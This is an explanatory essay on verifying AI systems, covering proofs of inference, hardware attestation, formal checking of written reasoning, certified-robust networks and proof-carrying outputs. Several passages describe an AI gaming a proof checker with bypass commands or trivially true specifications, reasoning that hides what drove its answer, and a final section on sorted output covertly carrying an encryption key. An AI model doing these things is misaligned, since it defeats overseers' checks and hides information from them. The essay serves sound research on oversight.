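
```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     AB = 19 22     C = 19 22
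    3 4         7 8          43 50         43 51
```

If r is (0, 1), then Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so the client catches the error. If r is (1, 0), then A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the client misses the error. The client would catch it with two of the four possible lists.

A wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2, however large the matrices are. Suppose the entry of C in row i and column j is wrong. If the other entries of r stay fixed, switching the jth from 0 to 1 changes the discrepancy in row i, so the discrepancy can't be zero for both values. At least half of the possible lists r therefore expose the error. After 20 independent trials, the chance of missing it is at most 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. For n = 10,000, those trials take about six billion steps, while recomputing the product takes a trillion.

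The server must not know r in advance. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C without being caught. The client can lower the chance of missing an error by drawing the entries of r from all the whole numbers below a large prime p, instead of just zero and one, and doing the arithmetic modulo p (keeping only the remainder after division by p). Then at most one value of the jth entry can hide the error, so a single trial misses it with probability at most 1/p.

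### From one multiplication to a whole network

The client needs A, B and C to use Freivalds' check. A company that sells access to a model won't hand over the weights, and few clients would want to handle billions of them. Cryptographers avoid this problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks that most such proofs for neural networks share.

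A commitment condenses a large body of data, such as the model's weights, into a short fingerprint. Once the provider publishes the fingerprint, it can't change the data. The provider can later "open" the commitment at chosen positions by revealing the values there and proving that they match the fingerprint.

The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a provider's claimed value for a huge sum without adding it up. This is useful because every entry in a matrix product is a sum. Take g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the true sum is 9. Suppose a dishonest provider claims 10.

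1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is 7x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. To get 10, the provider has to send a false formula, perhaps 8x + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. The provider's formula gives 41, while the true sum over y is now 36. So the provider needs another false formula, perhaps 21y + 10 instead of the true 16y + 10.
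3. The verifier picks a random y, say 3. The provider's formula gives 73. The verifier computes g(5, 3) = 58, and the fraud is exposed.

A provider that sends a false formula escapes detection only if the verifier happens to pick a random number at which the false formula and the true one agree. This is unlikely, because two different straight lines cross at most once and in practice the verifier chooses from an enormous range of numbers. Each round removes one variable, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs only one value of g, which the provider supplies by opening its commitments.

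The third building block handles functions such as the exponential in softmax, which are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. The two sides agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table.

A complete proof links these pieces from the first layer to the last. In *NanoZK* (2026), each layer has its own proof of a few kilobytes, and a fingerprint of the values passed between two layers links their proofs. The proof for layer 5 has to start from the same fingerprint where the proof for layer 4 ended. This is a step-by-step guarantee about an AI's computation, although so far only for small pieces. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of the published figures by the technology company noze, reports that the researchers measured complete transformer blocks only up to a width of 128. The smallest version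 of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a width of 768.

"Proof" means something slightly weaker here than it does for binary search, because a cheat could succeed by extraordinary luck or by breaking the cryptography, for instance by finding two sets of weights with the same fingerprint. These risks can be tiny in practice, but the assumption that neither happens belongs in the trusted base.

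### Why the arithmetic has to be exact

All these checks test whether two numbers are equal. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding can make A(Br) and (AB)r differ slightly even when the server is honest, but a client who tolerates small differences could be cheated. Proof systems therefore calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured convert the model to integers or fixed-point numbers first. Proving is slow partly because AI chips specialise in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while the numbers in a proof have between 31 and about 256 bits.

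The conversion changes the model a little, and the proof covers the converted version, so anyone combining the proof with safety tests should run the tests on that version too. The loss of quality can be small. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant loss of accuracy for the two small language models converted.

Exact arithmetic could also help with a problem from the previous section, where theorems about idealised networks failed to cover the floating-point networks that computers run. If researchers prove a bound for an integer network, and a proof of execution shows that the same network produced the reply, then the bound applies to the reply.

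Baluta (2026) warns in *Azkaban* that rounding can make a certificate worthless even when the proof of it is valid. Earlier systems let a company prove in zero knowledge that its secret network is fair, meaning that it treats similar people alike. But the methods for certifying fairness assume real arithmetic, like many of the verifiers in the previous section, while the proof systems use rather coarse fixed-point numbers. Baluta's system propagates intervals that allow for the rounding, much like the interval method for the two-neuron network. It supports feed-forward and convolutional networks and, as far as Baluta knows, is the first to certify robustness in zero knowledge.

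### What a proof of inference costs

Late in 2025, many researchers still considered such proofs far too slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025) called them impractical for production, citing zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. It also repeated an extrapolation that proving a reply of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) would take 18 days.

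That extrapolation was too pessimistic, because it multiplied the time for a full pass by the number of tokens. Xia and colleagues note that the 803 seconds covered a prompt of 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token. A model writes its reply one token at a time, but once the reply exists, a single pass over the whole text yields the model's prediction at every position. The provider can then prove that each token is one the model would have produced given the tokens before it. Gailly and colleagues use this kind of shortcut to certify complete replies, and their verifier takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

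In August 2026, the start-up Attestable published much higher speeds for a model with 31 billion parameters. noze points out that the company had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the measurement. Three months later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype.

| System | Largest model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
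|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve (2026) | 270 million | 1.4 | One CPU server |
| Attestable (2026) | 31 billion | 53 | One H100 GPU |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | 110 | One H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores |

These figures come from different hardware, security levels and input lengths, so they give only a rough idea of the progress. FlashProve's 400-billion-parameter test model, Llama 4 Maverick, uses only about 17 billion parameters for any one token, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that how much work the proof takes depends on this smaller number.

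Proofs of execution now take little enough time and computation to discuss seriously. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, currently the maximum, is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds. Generating the proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

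At that price, hardly anyone would prove every reply. A client could instead keep the replies and later demand proofs for a random 1 per cent of them, which would add about 72 per cent to the provider's GPU bill. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 1,000 of 100,000 replies, the client would almost certainly catch at least one. But a 1 per cent sample would miss a single tampered reply, such as altered instructions for a chemical plant, 99 times out of 100.

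Protocols that need less computation give up some certainty in a similar way. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the values inside the network but opens only those along a path of neurons, so the check can miss altered neurons outside that path. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM.

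FlashProve also shows how proofs about software and proofs of execution can support each other. The team proved the protocol sound in the proof assistant Lean and wrote a slow reference verifier that provably accepts only statements the theorem covers. A faster C++ verifier agreed with it on every test proof. However, Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug there should not let a false claim through, since the verifier would reject the claim, but the bug could leak information about the weights.

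### The right model can still give a dangerous answer

A valid proof of inference shows that the committed model produced this reply to this input. It would be just as valid if the model were deceptive or the reply contained a recipe for nerve gas. In the DNA company example, it guarantees that the approved program ran, even if that program has Bloch's bug.

The guarantee is still useful, because other safety measures depend on it. For example, an outside evaluator's test results are of little use to the public if the company then serves a different version of the model. According to a summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version is running is tractable with current methods and would let auditors tell whether their evaluation still applies. Developers also have a reason to want such proofs, which would expose an insider who had altered the model. Among the uses Anthropic suggests,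 Razzaq also lists a rule that companies may serve only approved models, which regulators could enforce with these proofs.

A dishonest provider could still add hidden instructions to the user's message, and the proof would be of little use to a user who didn't know the full input. It could also run the approved model 50 times and deliver the reply that suits it best, unless the proof fixes the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words. Delay is another problem, because FlashProve generates its proofs after the reply and takes almost four minutes for a batch of 24 requests. This may be acceptable for a chatbot, but an AI agent that acts immediately could do damage before anyone has a proof to check.

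### How a proof attaches to a physical machine

A client who receives a proof of inference doesn't need to trust the provider's machine, only the computer on which she checks the proof. A broken or malicious machine can't produce a valid proof of a false statement except by luck or by breaking the cryptography. A common objection to provably safe AI is that nobody can tell whether a real machine matches the one in the proof, since its wiring might differ from the design or its chip might have a back door. That objection has little force against proofs of inference.

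The objection is much stronger when the guarantee concerns what a machine does physically. A proof that the screening program returned "absent" for one sequence does not show that the DNA printer then printed that sequence rather than another. Proofs about particular runs also cannot rule out that the same machine was doing something else, such as secretly training a new model.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof certificate to a particular system. It mentions flexHEG, a proposal for security devices built into AI hardware, and concedes that people must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. In rough outline, the chip would hold a key that never leaves it. When it starts, it would compute a fingerprint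 of the software it has loaded and use the key to sign a statement of what it is running. If someone opened the casing, the chip would erase the key and could no longer sign anything.

Part of this already exists in commercial hardware. In 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs described servers that can prove they are trustworthy before they receive the keys to decrypt data. noze explains that a security chip measures each stage of the start-up, and a separate server releases the keys only if the measurements match the expected values. This is far faster than a cryptographic proof of every multiplication. But the client has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and NVIDIA's documentation excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the H100's protections. A government verifying what a rival's data centre is doing would worry about such attacks.

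Tamper-evident hardware therefore narrows the gap between the proof and the machine, but it does so through physical engineering. Experiments have to establish whether a casing reliably detects a drill or a laser, and their result becomes one more assumption in the trusted base.

### Turning written reasoning into formal steps

A proof of inference checks the reply only as a list of tokens, without regard to their meaning. To check the meaning, researchers use the intermediate reasoning that many language models write before their final answer. The usual method is autoformalisation, in which an AI translates ordinary language into statements that a proof checker or constraint solver can process. The software then tests whether each statement follows from the earlier ones.

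Suppose the DNA company has this rule: "An order that contains a listed fragment needs a licence, unless the customer is a registered hospital." A model reasons that an order contains a listed fragment, that the customer is a registered hospital, and that the order therefore needs no licence. To check the last step, a constraint solver looks for a situation in which the rule and the two facts are true but the conclusion is false. If no such situation exists, the step is valid.

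The result depends on how the AI translates the rule. One translation is "if an order is listed and the customer is not a hospital, it needs a licence". This leaves open whether hospitals need a licence, so the solver finds a case where one does and rejects the step. Another translation is "an order needs a licence exactly when it is listed and the customer is not a hospital", and with this one the step passes. Most readers would take the English sentence in the second way, but a lawyer might argue for the first, especially if another rule covers hospitals. Formalising the sentence usefully exposes the ambiguity, but the solver can't resolve it.

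Two systems from 2025 illustrate the approach. Safe, by Chengwu Liu and colleagues, checks mathematical reasoning by expressing the claim in each step in Lean and then searching for a formal proof of it. The researchers report better accuracy with several language models and datasets, and they collected 30,809 of the formal statements into a benchmark for other provers. VeriCoT, by Yu Feng and colleagues, translates steps into first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties. It also records whether each premise comes from the source document, an earlier step or common sense. In tests on logic puzzles, legal questions and biomedical questions, answers whose reasoning passed the check were more likely to be correct. The researchers could also use failed checks to prompt the model to revise its reasoning.

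Overall accuracy can improve even if many translations are wrong, but a guarantee for a particular answer requires every translation in its chain to be right.

### Where the translation breaks down

The checker tests only the formal statement, so an error in translation can let a wrong step pass. Suppose a coach covers 90 kilometres between 9:00 and 10:30, including a half-hour stop, and the question is how fast it travels while moving. A model writes that the speed is 90 / 1.5 = 60 kilometres per hour. If the translator extracts only the equation, Lean confirms it, because the arithmetic is correct. But the coach was moving for only one hour, so the right answer is 90 kilometres per hour. Lean could catch the mistake only if the formal statement defined 1.5 as the hours spent moving and included the stop.

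Formal languages also have conventions that can surprise people. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. If the translator uses natural numbers for bank balances, the checker will accept false conclusions, such as that an account overdrawn by $2 has a balance of zero.

The premises can also be wrong. Suppose the customer's name is "City Hospital Supplies", and the translator adds, as common sense, that any customer with "hospital" in its name is a registered hospital. The conclusion then follows from a false premise. VeriCoT lists its premises, which helps because a person can read them and object. Contradictory premises are worse, because no situation makes them all true and the solver will therefore find no counterexample to any conclusion. The system has to check that the premises are consistent first.

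Rejections can be misleading as well. A prover may fail to prove a step because the step is false, because the translation is poor, or because the proof is too hard to find in the time allowed, so a system that blocks every unproved step will block a lot of sound reasoning.

Much reasoning also has no obvious formal counterpart. A model that screens DNA orders might write that the customer's explanation sounds evasive, or that the order resembles one from last month. These could be the most important sentences in the assessment. The software can skip them, which leaves a gap in the checked reasoning, or it can introduce a symbol such as "evasive(customer)" and assume that the model has applied it correctly. The logic may then be valid, but the conclusion depends on a judgement that nobody has checked. The method suits mathematics and explicit rules much better than judgements about people.

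### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Even a perfect translation covers only what the model wrote. The network computes its answer in its activations, and the written reasoning can leave out something that influenced that computation. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

A common test of whether written reasoning is faithful is to ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the hint makes the model switch to B, faithful reasoning should mention it. In experiments between 2023 and 2025, models often switched and then gave a plausible argument for B without mentioning the hint. Models trained to reason at length acknowledged hints more often than earlier ones, but still often failed to. In other experiments, researchers altered or cut short the written reasoning,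 and the final answer sometimes stayed the same, which suggests that the model didn't need those steps. Written reasoning is probably more informative on hard problems, where the model can't work out the answer without writing down intermediate results.

A proof of inference could establish that the committed model generated these reasoning tokens and that nobody rewrote them afterwards. It would cover all the arithmetic that led to the answer, without showing what any of it means. People can examine the meaning of formalised reasoning, but even with such a proof, that reasoning may have played little part in producing the answer. For a guarantee that covers the whole computation and has a meaning people can examine, researchers would have to explain in human terms what the activations represent. They can't yet do that for large models in enough detail to support a proof.

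How much unfaithfulness matters depends on what people want to learn. If a model writes a valid derivation of a theorem from accepted axioms, the theorem is true no matter how the model found it. But suppose the company wants to know whether the model approved a suspicious order because the rules allowed it or because the customer had planted an instruction in the order form. The written argument from the rules could pass every formal check either way.

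## Design constraints that make an AI component verifiable

Steve Omohundro argues that engineers can design systems whose safety they can prove, just as they can prove that binary search stops. People sometimes give up on proofs about AI because no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, but he replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems. For an AI component, this means choosing an architecture, a training method and a number format that suit the proof, rather than training whatever network works best. These constraints make more properties provable but usually reduce accuracy. In experiments from 2026, the reduction ranged from almost nothing on handwritten digits to 20 percentage points on small photographs.

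### Networks that cannot stretch distances

A network's Lipschitz constant is the limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. The easiest estimate of this constant for a trained network is usually far too high to be useful, so some researchers build networks whose constant is small from the start.

A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound on the network's constant, but this bound can be far above the true value. Suppose one layer takes two numbers, doubles the first and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but the pair leaves every input unchanged, so its true constant is 1. For twenty such pairs in a row, the bound would be about a trillion and the true constant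 would still be 1.

Rotations and reflections avoid this problem because they preserve every distance. If all the matrices in a network are of this kind, and the functions between them never stretch distances either, the constant is at most 1 however many layers there are. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of methods for training such networks. Some methods penalize deviation from the permitted matrices, which keeps the network only roughly within the limit. Stricter methods compute each matrix with a formula that can produce only permitted ones, or change the training algorithm so that every update produces a permitted matrix.

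Certifying an answer then takes a single run of the network. If the input moves by a distance d, the list of output scores also moves by at most d. The gap between the top two scores can therefore shrink by at most √2 × d, which happens when the top score falls and the second rises by the same amount. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one photograph. The constrained network has a gap of 0.34, which guarantees its answer for all changes up to a distance of 0.24. The ordinary network has a gap of 10.2, but a change of only 0.07 is enough to flip its answer.

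Until recently, networks of this type were small and performed poorly on large sets of photographs. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them up to two billion parameters and tested them on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The largest network classified 57.0 per cent of the test images correctly. For 41.2 per cent of the images, its answer was both correct and certified to stay the same under any change of up to 36/255, enough to alter one colour value in one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps. The best earlier network of this type trained on the same data reached 49.3 and 37.6 per cent.

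Hu and colleagues had to accept lower accuracy to certify larger changes. For changes of up to 1, a separately trained network was right on 41.0 per cent of images and was certified on 22.4 per cent. Even a change of 1 is small, because spreading it evenly over a typical image of 224 × 224 pixels alters each colour value by less than one step. Unconstrained networks have exceeded 85 per cent accuracy on ImageNet for years, though some learned from far more data. Performance was still improving as Hu and colleagues enlarged their networks, so the gap may narrow.

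Language models pose a bigger problem because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies together quantities that each depend on the input, and such products can become steeper without limit, as x² does when x grows. LipNeXt mixes information without attention, by shifting parts of the data between neighbouring positions. Researchers have devised versions of attention with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of the best image networks. For text classifiers, one method certifies that the label will not change under a certain number of edits. That could help against deliberate misspellings, but rephrasing a whole sentence would soon exceed the limit.

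Like other robustness proofs, these certificates show that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. They also depend on the Lipschitz constant being right. Some certifiers estimate it with a procedure that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and overstates the guarantee. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers and approximates its rotations, correcting the accumulated error once per pass through the data. A strict proof would have to account for any remaining error.

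### Training against the verifier's bounds

Developers can also keep an ordinary architecture and train it to be easy to verify. At each training step, the program propagates an interval around the example through the network, as in the two-neuron network described earlier. It uses the output ranges to compute the lowest score the right answer could get and the highest score each wrong answer could get, then adjusts the parameters to improve this worst case. The network learns to classify in a way that can be confirmed even with crude interval bounds.

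Training with tighter bounds surprisingly gives worse results in practice, apparently because tighter bounds make the training objective less smooth. Training only on worst-case interval bounds also restricts the network too much, so the best methods combine these bounds with training on actual attacks.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured the tradeoffs of training a network to be verifiable. They first trained a "teacher" network to resist attacks, without regard to verification. They then trained a "student" with the same architecture to imitate the teacher on attacked images while keeping the student's interval bounds tight.

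| Images and largest change per pixel | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student under attack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The last two columns are close, so the verifier settles nearly every case on the student networks. It could not prove the teachers robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, however, the teachers withstood attacks more often than their students did, so the failed proofs don't show that the teachers were fragile. A developer who chooses the student gets a proof but gives up accuracy and some measured robustness.

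The table understates the loss of accuracy, because the teachers had already lost some when they were trained to resist attacks. Ordinary networks can exceed 95 per cent on CIFAR-10. Published results in this field also tend to be too optimistic. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that researchers commonly tune their methods on the same images they use for the final test. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were worse in every comparison.

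Older methods turned out to do much better than people had thought when tuned properly. For larger changes to CIFAR-10 images, progress has stalled, and the original interval method from 2019 is still among the best. For smaller changes, newer methods have improved both accuracy and the share of certified answers.

A less restrictive approach is to train the network so that its neurons tend to stay on the same side of zero when the input changes slightly, which leaves the verifier fewer cases to check. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports faster verification with no loss of accuracy on three datasets of small images, though faster verification does not by itself make the network more robust.

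### Sparse networks, whole numbers and narrow tasks

Researchers can also force most of a network's parameters to be zero. Fewer connections leave fewer places where errors in the bounds can add up, and they make the network easier to understand. Gross and colleagues used this kind of understanding to shorten their proofs.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes small language models trained this way. The researchers isolated the part of a model responsible for a simple behaviour by removing everything the behaviour did not need. The paper reports that the remaining part was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), people can explain many of the remaining parameters individually, which they mostly cannot do in ordinary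 models.

Greater sparsity makes a model of a given size less capable. A larger model can make up for this, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that sparse training currently needs much more computation than ordinary training. It also says that models are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

These small circuits help explain a network's behaviour but don't yet guarantee it. To test a circuit, researchers replace the activity of the rest of the network with its average value and check that the behaviour remains. An unusual input could still activate a connection outside the circuit, and a proof would have to bound that connection's effect. Proving something about a sparse copy, one with many connections removed, is also not enough to guarantee it for the original network, which may have weaknesses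 the copy lacks. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) uses sparse copies to find attacks on the original faster, which works because anyone can test a suspected attack on the original.

Exact arithmetic is probably the easiest constraint to meet, because proofs of execution already require whole numbers. Whole numbers also remove the rounding errors that can undermine proofs about a network, provided that no sum overflows. Designers can rule out overflow with a simple calculation. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers has a magnitude of at most 16,384, so a signed 32-bit total can safely hold the sum of about 131,000 such products.

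In theory, verifying whole-number networks need not be much harder than verifying networks that use exact fractions. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that the problem stays in the same complexity class for the usual specifications, such as one score always exceeding another. It can become much harder if the network rescales its numbers during the run and the specification concerns individual bits. The loss of accuracy from using whole numbers can be small, as it was for the models Gailly and colleagues converted, so most of the remaining work is on the verification tools.

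Developers could also replace one general network with several small ones that each do a single job. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks, for example, are easier to verify because they are small and because their five inputs have clear meanings, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. An engineer can therefore require the network to advise a sharp right turn whenever another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. This rule would be hard to express in terms of the pixels in a camera image.

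However, the system still has to locate the other aircraft. If a camera and a large vision network do that, the hardest part of the problem has moved to an unverified component. Splitting up a job also requires someone to know in advance what the tasks are and how the parts should interact, but a general language model is valuable largely because it can handle requests its developers never listed.

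### Turning a network into a program

A more radical option is to deploy verified code in place of the networks that discovered it. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are powerful because small adjustments to their parameters can steadily improve them, which makes learning efficient. This advantage no longer matters after training, and ordinary software could then do the same job. They therefore expect no loss of performance from translating what the network has learned into verified code.

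Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested this idea on simple tasks with lists of numbers. Tegmark was one of the researchers. Their program, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update an internal state after each. It proceeds in four steps:

1. It searches for the smallest network that performs the task with 100 per cent accuracy on test data.
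2. It rewrites the network's parameters in a simpler form that leaves its behaviour unchanged, and rounds those that are almost whole numbers.
3. It looks for clusters among the internal states and tries to label them with bits or whole numbers. If the states lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for instance, they are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so the network may be using them to represent 1, 2, 4 and 5.
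4. It lists how each state and input lead to the next state, searches for a short formula that fits the list, and writes the result as a Python program.

One network had learned to add binary numbers. Its internal states formed four clusters, which stood for the four combinations of an output digit and a carry. From these, MIPS recovered the method that children learn at school:

```
carry = 0
for each position, from right to left:
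    digit = 1 if one or three of (a, b, carry) are 1, otherwise 0
    carry = 1 if two or three of (a, b, carry) are 1, otherwise 0
```

The researchers then proved by hand, in the verification language Dafny, that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The original network had been tested only on short lists. A suitable invariant for the proof is that after k positions, the number formed by the digits written so far, plus the carry times 2^k, equals the sum of the numbers formed by the last k digits of each input.

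The proof does not depend on whether the program faithfully copies the network. If MIPS had extracted a different algorithm from the one the network uses, the proof would have failed or the program would have been correct for a different reason. Extraction therefore doesn't have to be trustworthy, as long as someone can specify what the program should do.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, or 52 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw examples of the inputs and outputs and had to write a program, solved 30. Together they solved 43. Michaud and colleagues excluded tasks that their networks failed to learn perfectly, which raised the success rate of MIPS.

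Many of the tasks MIPS failed on look trivial. It extracted a program for addition modulo 3, but not for addition modulo 4 or for finding the largest number seen so far. Sometimes the states were so noisy that a few entries in the list were wrong and no formula fit. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number, the network represented information as a continuous quantity instead of separate states, as language models probably do too.

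Later work studies transformers. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from a "Discrete Transformer", which is designed to make this possible. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates small GPT-2-type transformers into RASP, a programming language that mirrors how transformers work. With one simplification of the network, the translation is exact, but the program grows exponentially with the number of layers because information can pass through each layer or go around it. Twelve layers allow at least 4,096 routes, and 100 layers about 10^30. The researchers therefore search for a small part of the program that reproduces the behaviour. For simple algorithmic tasks, this part is often short and readable.

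### A rocket and a mother's face

In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk from 2025, Tegmark said he expects it to become easier to extract an AI's knowledge as verified software as AI improves. He observed that cats cannot write code, whereas people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs. He conjectured that this fraction grows with intelligence, so a system close to superintelligence would be very good at exporting its knowledge this way. As an example, he said that if Yoshua Bengio discovered a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

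The Singapore Consensus contrasts knowledge that people can write down as an algorithm, such as how to steer a rocket, with knowledge they can't, such as how they recognise their own mother. Perhaps they can't write down the second kind because they have no access to what their brains are doing. If so, a more intelligent system that could inspect its own parameters might be able to write it down, as Tegmark hopes.

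But recognising a face may instead depend on thousands of faint regularities that have no short description. If so, even a superintelligence could export them only as an enormous program. A trained network is already such a program in a trivial sense, because it is a list of multiplications and additions, but writing that list out in Python would make it no easier to verify.

The two tasks also differ in whether anyone can specify what to prove. An engineer can specify that the rocket must reach the docking port below a certain speed without running out of fuel. Nobody can write such a specification in terms of pixels for a particular woman's face or for a pedestrian. The conjecture could therefore be true even if much of perception remains impossible to verify. The experiments so far provide little evidence about this, because people already knew short programs for the tasks tested. A better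 test would be whether more capable models produce simpler programs for tasks such as recognising faces, with specifications that people accept.

### Whether verifiable components can compete

The main practical objection is that explicit software is unlikely to beat machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Engineers spent decades writing programs to recognise objects or translate languages, and learned systems overtook those programs. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves write that machine-learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code.

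Their reply, that a trained network has no special advantage over other software, is correct in principle, since the network is itself a program and some program can therefore always match it. But they need a program that matches the network and also has a proof, and nobody has shown that one exists for translation or conversation. Even much weaker guarantees have often reduced performance substantially where researchers have measured the effect. A company that accepted a drop in accuracy from 74 to 54 per cent would probably lose its customers to one that did not.

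Competition would matter less if everyone had to follow the same rules. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that won't run unproved software, and they want it to become a global standard. Governments might require it for a few dangerous uses, such as DNA synthesis. The requirement would be much harder to justify for medical diagnosis, where using a verified but less accurate system could lead to more deaths.

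Most systems will therefore probably keep some learned behaviour that nobody has verified, and designers can try to limit what depends on it. The DNA company could use verified code to check orders against its list, and a language model to judge whether a customer's explanation sounds evasive. If the model can only block orders, a proof that no listed fragment goes out without a licence holds however badly the model behaves. The proof does not cover dangerous orders that are not on the list, so the company still depends on the model's judgement to stop a customer who places one and tells a convincing story.

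## Verifying what an AI produces instead of the AI itself

It is possible to prove that an AI's output is correct without proving anything about the AI itself. The DNA company might ask a language model to write a new screening program and use it only if it comes with a proof of correctness. The company would then need no guarantee about the model's billions of parameters. This approach has become much more practical in the past two years because AI is now very good at writing proofs. But someone still has to state exactly what the output should do, and that has not become easy.

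### How a gatekeeper works

The gatekeeper from the guaranteed safe AI framework works in four steps:

1. People write a specification of the thing they want, such as a program, a circuit design or a delivery schedule.
2. An untrusted AI proposes a candidate, together with a proof certificate.
3. A small trusted checker tests whether the certificate proves that this candidate meets this specification.
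4. If it does, the gatekeeper releases the candidate. If not, the gatekeeper discards it and may send the AI an error message so that it can try again.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best applications for language models, because the checker rejects any hallucinated proof and the model has to try again.

Verifying an AI's output works only if the AI cannot change the specification or switch off the checker. Proof languages have commands that bypass the checker, and these have legitimate uses. In Lean, "sorry" marks a proof that the programmer hasn't finished, and in Dafny, "assume(false)" makes any claim after it provable. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write programs with proofs in *A benchmark for vericoding*, and had to screen every answer for such commands. They also stopped the models from replacing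 a difficult requirement with one that is always true.

### What a specification of sorting has to include

Even a simple task can be hard to specify. Suppose the AI has to sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the numbers in the output never decrease. The empty list meets this specification because it has no numbers out of order, so an AI trained to pass the checker could learn to return the empty list every time.

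The specification must therefore also require the output to contain each number exactly as often as the input does. If it required only that the input and output contain the same distinct numbers, it would permit the answer 1, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3, even though one of the threes is missing.

To make this easy to check, the AI can supply a list of the positions its numbers came from. For 3, 1, 3 it would return the output 1, 3, 3 and the positions 2, 1, 3. If the input has n numbers and both lists have n entries, the checker runs this program:

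```
for k = 1 to n:
    p = position[k]
    reject if p is not from 1 to n, or if p is already ticked off
    tick off p
    reject if output[k] ≠ input[p]
for k = 1 to n − 1:
    reject if output[k] > output[k+1]
accept
```

The list of positions is a proof certificate for this one output. The checker needs only a few steps per number, and it works no matter how the AI sorted the list. An AI could instead write a sorting program with a proof that the program sorts every list correctly, like the proof for binary search.

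### A correct answer can carry a hidden message

Now suppose the AI has to sort a list of customer records by date, and five records have the same date. The specification permits any order among records with the same date, so the checker would accept any of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 answers. The AI's choice among them can convey log₂ 120, or about 6.9, bits of information. With 60 records of the same date, the order could convey 272 bits, enough to hide a 256-bit encryption key.

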